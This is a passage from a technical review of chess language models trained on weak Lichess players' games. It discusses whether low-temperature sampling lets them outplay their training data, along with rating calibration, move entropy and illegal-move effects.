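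Selection can work even if most people share a misconception, provided that those who know better supply most of the data on that subject. Write $g_A(s)$ and $g_B(s)$ for the shares of the data that experts A and B supply in situation $s$, and $r_A(s)$ and $r_B(s)$ for their average rewards there. Abreu and colleagues prove that for the mixture to beat both experts, it must be true that

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D}\big[(r_A(s) - r_B(s))(g_A(s) - g_B(s))\big] > 0$$

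At a temperature of one, then, a mixture can beat every expert in it only if the better expert in a situation is, on the whole, also the more frequent one. Suppose that A finds the good move 90% of the time in one type of position and 30% in another, while B does the reverse. If the two types are equally common, each scores 0.6. If each supplies 80% of the data for their better type, the mixture scores $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78$. The condition is not sufficient, because it can also hold when A is better everywhere, and then no mixture of the two can beat A at this temperature.

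Cunningham makes the same point about writing, where an imitator benefits when the people who write most about a subject know most about it. Chess players can be selective to some extent, since they choose openings they know. But when they reach a position they play badly, they can't leave it to someone else and must play on or resign.

In the selection test, each expert knew either 1% or 10% of the facts overall, concentrated in particular subjects. With enough experts, the model was almost perfectly accurate, and its accuracy rose as the experts kept more closely to what they knew. The false beliefs again appear to have been random, so a vote among the experts may have contributed here too.

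The combined grandmaster model of Frisoni and colleagues is an example of selection in chess, although a trained network does the selecting. Against Stockfish's weakest level, the combined model scored 15 percentage points more than the original Lichess model and up to three points more than a model made by averaging the copies' weights. It also beat versions whose copies had trained on random portions of the same games, so keeping the players separate seems to have helped. It did not beat the grandmasters themselves. Frisoni and colleagues tested strength only against Stockfish's lower levels, and a score of about 69% against the weakest is far below grandmaster strength.

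Generalization means answering questions that none of the experts can answer. The model has to combine what different experts know, which requires a shared structure and enough examples of combining facts. Abreu and colleagues tested this with questions that linked two facts known to different experts, such as which award the screenwriter of a certain film won. The training texts included up to 80,000 linked facts that a single expert knew. With all 80,000, a billion-parameter model answered 34% of the new questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing based on common answers. More varied wording raised the model's accuracy to 37%.

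The model's accuracy rose above 60% when it could write down the intermediate fact before answering. Abreu and colleagues point out that this turns the task into selection, because some expert knows each step. A chess model that outputs only moves has no comparable place to write intermediate steps. Yet most positions after the opening are new to it, so even the vote among players relies on some generalization.

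## The test on weak Lichess players

Low-temperature sampling improves on the players it imitates only if their mistakes are scattered over many moves, and no proof can establish that about real people. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained models on games between weak Lichess players and measured how well each one played at different temperatures. They named the models ChessFormer. (The 2026 network called Chessformer, which takes the board as input, is unrelated.)

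### Three rating ceilings

The researchers trained three models on games drawn from about a billion played on Lichess between January and October 2023. They capped the players' ratings at 1000 for the first model, 1300 for the second, and 1500 for the third. Each model has 50 million parameters and generates PGN one character at a time, using a 32-character vocabulary like that of Karvonen's models. The training text included each game's moves and result but not the players' ratings.

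Each model trained for 100,000 weight updates on batches of about 125,000 characters, or 12.5 billion characters in all. Karvonen's 16-layer Lichess model, which is the same size, processed almost five times as much text.

The models played 100 games against Stockfish at each of levels 1, 3 and 5, so each rating is based on 300 games. The temperature ranged from 0.001, which is nearly greedy decoding, to 1.5, where the model plays more erratically than the players in its training games. No program filtered out illegal moves. If a model failed to produce a legal move in five attempts, it lost the game.

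The researchers first rated Stockfish so that they could put the results on the Lichess scale. They had three levels of Stockfish play several hundred games on Lichess against three Maia bots, which imitate players rated 1100 to 1200, 1500 to 1600 and 1900 to 2000. The Stockfish levels were rated 1552, 1842 and 2142.

At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of about 1500, although the figure for the 1000 model is about 1450 elsewhere in the paper. Both passed their ceilings only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The 1500 model did not pass its ceiling.

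### How secure the ratings are

The table uses the Elo formula to give a sense of how large these gains are. It shows how many points players of three strengths should expect from 100 games against each level of Stockfish.

| Opponent | Player rated 1000 | Player rated 1300 | Player rated 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (1552) | 4.0 | 19.0 | 42.6 |
| Level 3 (1842) | 0.8 | 4.2 | 12.3 |
| Level 5 (2142) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
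| Total from 300 games | 5 | 24 | 57 |

Chance would rarely change a total of 57 by more than about 12 points, so 300 games are enough to easily tell a model that plays at 1500 from a player rated 1000 or 1300.

A systematic error in the scale is harder to rule out, because the models never played the people they are supposed to surpass. The comparison links people to Maia, Maia to Stockfish, and Stockfish to the models. Stockfish's weaker levels add random errors to the engine's evaluation of its best moves, but people make mistakes differently. A model could be better or worse at exploiting those random errors than at beating people with the same rating.

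The clock may also favour the models. People sometimes lose good positions because they run out of time, which lowers their ratings. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026), a report on a chess transformer that follows written descriptions of a playing style, found that 24.5% of blitz games on Lichess end this way. A bot that moves at once avoids these losses, so it may earn a higher rating than a person who chooses moves of the same quality. This could inflate Maia's ratings and, through the calibration of Stockfish, the ChessFormers' ratings too.

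None of this seems likely to account for a margin of 450 points or more, but the 1300 model's margin of about 200 is less certain. The effect of temperature is more certain than either margin, because the same model faces the same opponents at every temperature, so an error in the scale would shift all of the model's ratings together.

### Where the gain comes from

Zhang and colleagues next asked whether a low temperature helps a little on every move or a lot on a few. They took 100 games that the 1000 model had played at a temperature of 0.001 against Stockfish's level 1. In each position where the model had moved, they also drew 100 moves from it at a temperature of one, then had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each move. The difference between the two settings, which they call favor, is

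$$F(s) = \sum_a \pi_{0.001}(a \mid s)\, r(s,a) \;-\; \sum_a \pi_{1}(a \mid s)\, r(s,a)$$

where $\pi_T$ gives the model's move probabilities at temperature $T$, and $r(s,a)$ is Stockfish's estimate after the move $a$. The games averaged 38.2 moves by the model, which gives about 3,820 positions and 382,000 sampled moves. The researchers repeated the analysis for a temperature of 0.75.

| Temperature | Mean chance of winning | Gain, in percentage points | Stockfish's first choice | Among its top three | Among its top five |
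|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.80% | – | 22.6% | 44.0% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.79% | 0.99 | 25.1% | 47.8% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 39.95% | 2.15 | 29.6% | 54.3% | 66.9% |

Lowering the temperature hardly changes the expected result in most positions, but in some it adds more than five percentage points. A gain of that size could arise if the model had a one-in-eight chance, when sampling at a temperature of one, of making a blunder that lowers the expected result by 40 points, and the lower temperature removed that chance. In one of the paper's examples, White has pinned Black's rook to the queen, and every move except rook to e4 loses heavily. Lowering the temperature concentrates the model's probability on that move.

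The gain of 2.15 points per move helps locate the improvement but can't be converted into a rating, so its small size doesn't rule out a rise of several hundred rating points. Over 38 moves it would add up to about 82 points, which is too much, since the low-temperature model still scores below 50% against this opponent. The estimates can't be summed because Stockfish evaluates each position as if strong players would continue the game, while opponents at this level often fail to punish a blunder or soon blunder themselves.

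The paper describes the effect as "just denoising of errors" and states that it has no evidence of new abstract reasoning, or of solutions that a human expert could not devise. The measurements are consistent with this. A lower temperature only makes the model more consistently choose the move to which it already gives the highest probability, and even then its move differs from Stockfish's first choice about 70% of the time.

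They also tried lower temperatures on a reading-comprehension test, using language models with between 163 million and 7 billion parameters, and the answers improved. This supports the idea that low temperatures remove errors in other tasks too. It does not show transcendence, because they did not compare the models with the people whose writing the models learned from.

Earlier work on Maia gives some independent evidence about the favourite moves of weak players. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) reports that each Maia network is usually best at predicting players one rating band above those it learned from. One would expect this if taking the most probable move removes some of the scattered mistakes. Stronger players are also easier to predict in general, which could explain part of the shift but not all of it, because the networks don't all do best on the strongest players.

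The same study found that any two Maia networks choose the same move in 65% to 79% of positions, even though they learned from players of very different strength. Weak and strong players therefore often share a favourite move, and much of the difference between them must come from how often they play something else. Their favourites differ in the remaining 21% to 35% of positions, and if the weaker players' favourite is a mistake there, lowering the temperature will only make the model play it more often.

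### Variety falls as the ceiling rises

To explain why the 1500 model fell short, Zhang and colleagues measured how varied the moves were in each corpus. They used the entropy of the moves in a position, divided by its largest possible value:

$$H_{\text{norm}}(s) = \frac{-\sum_a \hat\pi(a \mid s)\,\log_2 \hat\pi(a \mid s)}{\log_2 |W(s)|}$$

Here $\hat\pi(a \mid s)$ is the share of players who chose move $a$ in the position, and $|W(s)|$ is the number of legal moves. The result is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if all legal moves are equally common. The example position after 3.d4 h6 has 36 legal moves, so an even split among four of them would give $2/5.17$, or about 0.39.

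Estimating the entropy of players' moves requires many recorded moves from the same position. The researchers sampled a million games from each corpus and kept the positions with more than 100 recorded moves. This left 2,681 positions in the 1000 corpus, 3,037 in the 1300 corpus and 3,169 in the 1500 corpus. The average entropy fell each time the rating ceiling rose.

The trend itself is plausible. *UniMaia* (2026), which describes a chess model that people can steer with written prompts, reports that moves generally become easier to predict as players' ratings rise, and attributes this to stronger players being more consistent.

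Zhang and colleagues infer that the 1500 model failed because its corpus lacked variety. They think a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500-rated player who makes additional random mistakes, so a vote among many such players can remove those mistakes and recover play at about 1500. A player rated 1500 is less like a 2000-rated player with random mistakes added, so a vote among 1500-rated players has fewer such mistakes to remove.

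### Whether variety explains the failure

With only three corpora and one model for each, the effect of variety is hard to separate from the effects of anything else that changes with the ceiling. As the ceiling rises, the average player gets stronger and probably blunders less often. Either change would correlate with the results as well as entropy does.

Every game under the 1000 ceiling also falls under the 1500 ceiling, so the 1500 corpus contains a wider range of players. Its entropy is lower because the added players are more consistent and, most likely, more numerous. In this experiment, "less diverse" therefore means that players agree more often in common positions, not that they are more alike in strength.

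Even the entropy comparison is imperfect, because the average is taken over a different set of common positions for each corpus. The 1500 corpus has 488 more common positions than the 1000 corpus, perhaps because stronger players follow standard openings for longer. If the extra positions have one well-known reply, they lower the average entropy even if people play the same way everywhere else. Measuring all three corpora on the positions they share would remove this problem.

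A more serious problem is that the measure misses most of the game. According to the paper, most positions after about move 16 occur only once, so its figures cover openings, the start of the middlegame and some endgames. The critical positions where a low temperature improves play may well come later. Variety in the opening is also often harmless. If half of the players begin with e4 and half with d4, the entropy rises, but neither group has made a mistake for the vote to remove.

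Equal entropy can hide opposite effects, as the earlier bishop examples showed. The relevant comparison is between the quality of the most common move and the average quality of the moves people play. Researchers could use Stockfish to make this comparison in the common positions, without training anything. If the most common move's advantage shrinks as the ceiling rises, that would be much better evidence for the authors' explanation than the fall in entropy. They could also repeat the favor analysis for the 1500 model, since the published one covers only the 1000 model.

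A proper test would change how varied the players' mistakes are while keeping their strength fixed. Abreu and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the chess study, did this with their invented facts by varying the number of experts while keeping the share of facts each expert knew the same. Their model reached high accuracy when the experts' errors were independent, but they warn that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so the experiment doesn't show how independent chess players' errors are.

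A limit on playing strength could also explain these results. The two models that passed their ceilings both ended near 1500, the rating that the third had to exceed. If a model of this size, after this much training, can't play much better than 1500 whatever games it learns from, the first two would pass their ceilings and the third would not, even if all three corpora were equally varied.

The training details partly support this. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights, was due to decline over 400,000 updates, but training ended after 100,000, when the rate was still close to 90% of its peak. Longer training would probably have made the models stronger. If a 1500 model trained to the end of that schedule passed its ceiling, a lack of variety could not have held the first one back.

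A later comparison also suggests that 50 million parameters are not the limit. Frisoni and colleagues trained models to imitate grandmasters, starting from each of the three ChessFormers and from Karvonen's 16-layer model. The models built from ChessFormers improved slightly as the rating ceiling rose, but those built from Karvonen's model played clearly better. They credit the more varied play in its corpus, which had no rating limit. But that corpus also contained stronger players, and Karvonen's model had trained on far more text, so the comparison doesn't show which of the three made the difference.

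### How much of the gain is fewer illegal moves

A model that plays its most probable move should make illegal moves less often than one that samples, and an illegal move can lose a game the model was winning. Some of the rise in rating could therefore come from fewer illegal moves instead of better chess.

Another result from Frisoni and colleagues shows how large the effect could be. Their copies of grandmasters play greedily and lose on the first illegal move. Allowing only legal moves raised the average score of the five best copies against Stockfish's weakest level from 64.1% to 77.1%, a gain of about 110 rating points by the Elo formula.

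The ChessFormer test gives the model five attempts at a legal move, which makes a large effect of this kind unlikely. If 2% of the moves sampled at a temperature of one are illegal and the attempts are independent, all five fail about three times in a billion. At a temperature of 0.001, a second attempt nearly always repeats the first, so the model usually loses the game if its top choice is illegal (assuming that the program doesn't raise the temperature between attempts). The extra attempts therefore help more at a temperature of one, which, if anything, hides part of the benefit of a low temperature. Above a temperature of one, where the output can become garbled, illegal moves may explain more of the poor results.

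Sampling can increase failures much more when the model gets no repeated attempts. Balogh and Jelasity tested their models with greedy decoding and two kinds of sampling, one from the four most probable tokens and the other from the smallest group of tokens that together have 90% of the probability. The table shows the share of games in which each next-token model failed when White played the model's own preferred legal moves. The sampling figures are averages of three runs.

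| Corpus | Greedy | Top four tokens | Top 90% of probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 10 million games | 17.2% | 31.5% | 40.8% |
| Stockfish, 7.9 million games | 19.0% | 26.3% | 22.6% |
| Lichess, 16.2 million games | 28.7% | 62.3% | 50.7% |
| Random, 2 million games | 40.8% | 74.5% | 80.5% |
| Random, 500,000 games | 41.9% | 93.7% | 95.1% |
| Millionbase, 500,000 games | 51.3% | 95.2% | 96.7% |

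Sampling raises the failure rate for every corpus. The 90% rule produces more failures than sampling from four tokens for the model trained on 10 million random games, but fewer for the Lichess model. Random play spreads probability over many moves, so the 90% rule keeps many tokens, including some doubtful ones. A model trained on human games often puts most of its probability on one or two tokens, so the rule keeps only those.

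The Lichess model's failure rate more than doubles under top-four sampling, but illegal moves may not account for the whole increase. Most of its failures in this test under greedy decoding were false endings, and Balogh and Jelasity give no such breakdown for sampling. People on Lichess resign, so a model that imitates them should end some games early. Greedy decoding ends a game only when the end-of-game marker is the most probable token, while sampling can pick the marker whenever it is among the top four.

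Resignations seem to contribute to the Lichess model's higher failure rate under top-four sampling. Its failure rate rises by 34 points, compared with only 7 for the Stockfish model, whose corpus is also large but contains no resignations. Resignations can't explain the rise for the models trained on random games, which contain none either. For the two smallest corpora, where illegal moves already caused most of the failures under greedy decoding, sampling probably leads to many more illegal moves.

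Balogh and Jelasity's models write UCI moves, have more parameters than the ChessFormers, and fail at the first error. Their Lichess corpus has no rating ceiling, and their test does not measure playing strength. Their results show that the choice between greedy play and sampling can strongly affect how often a model fails, but not how many of the ChessFormers' rating points come from legality. Rating the three ChessFormers again at both temperatures, with only legal moves allowed, would measure this directly. Any remaining gain would come from choosing better moves.

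### Later uses of the three models

No one appears to have repeated the full experiment since 2024 by training new models under rating ceilings and testing them at different temperatures. Frisoni and colleagues came closest by reusing the released models, but they trained them further on grandmasters' games and used only greedy play. Badanin played CHSM8 against several opponents, including the 1500 model, but these matches compare two models' strength without testing either against its training ceiling.

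CHSM8 can't serve as a repetition of the test at a higher level because its training games were selected by a minimum player rating instead of a maximum. It learned from more than a billion Lichess games in which both players were rated at least 1800. Playing its highest-scoring legal move, it reached 1837 on Stockfish's own rating scale, which Badanin warns is not the Lichess scale.

There also seems to be no published comparison of how well the board can be decoded from models trained on games with different rating ceilings. In the nearest result, Jiao and colleagues found that changing Maia-2's rating setting hardly affected probe accuracy in any category of chess concept. But Maia-2 is a single model trained on games from players at every level, so this result can't show whether training only on weak players' games makes a model represent the position less accurately.

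The three ChessFormers have the same design and length of training, so researchers could use them to test whether weak play teaches board tracking as well as stronger play does. They could fit board probes to each model and score the probes on the same set of games. If the 1000 model tracks the pieces less well than the 1500 model, some of its mistakes would be its own rather than copies of the players' mistakes, and lowering the temperature might not remove them.
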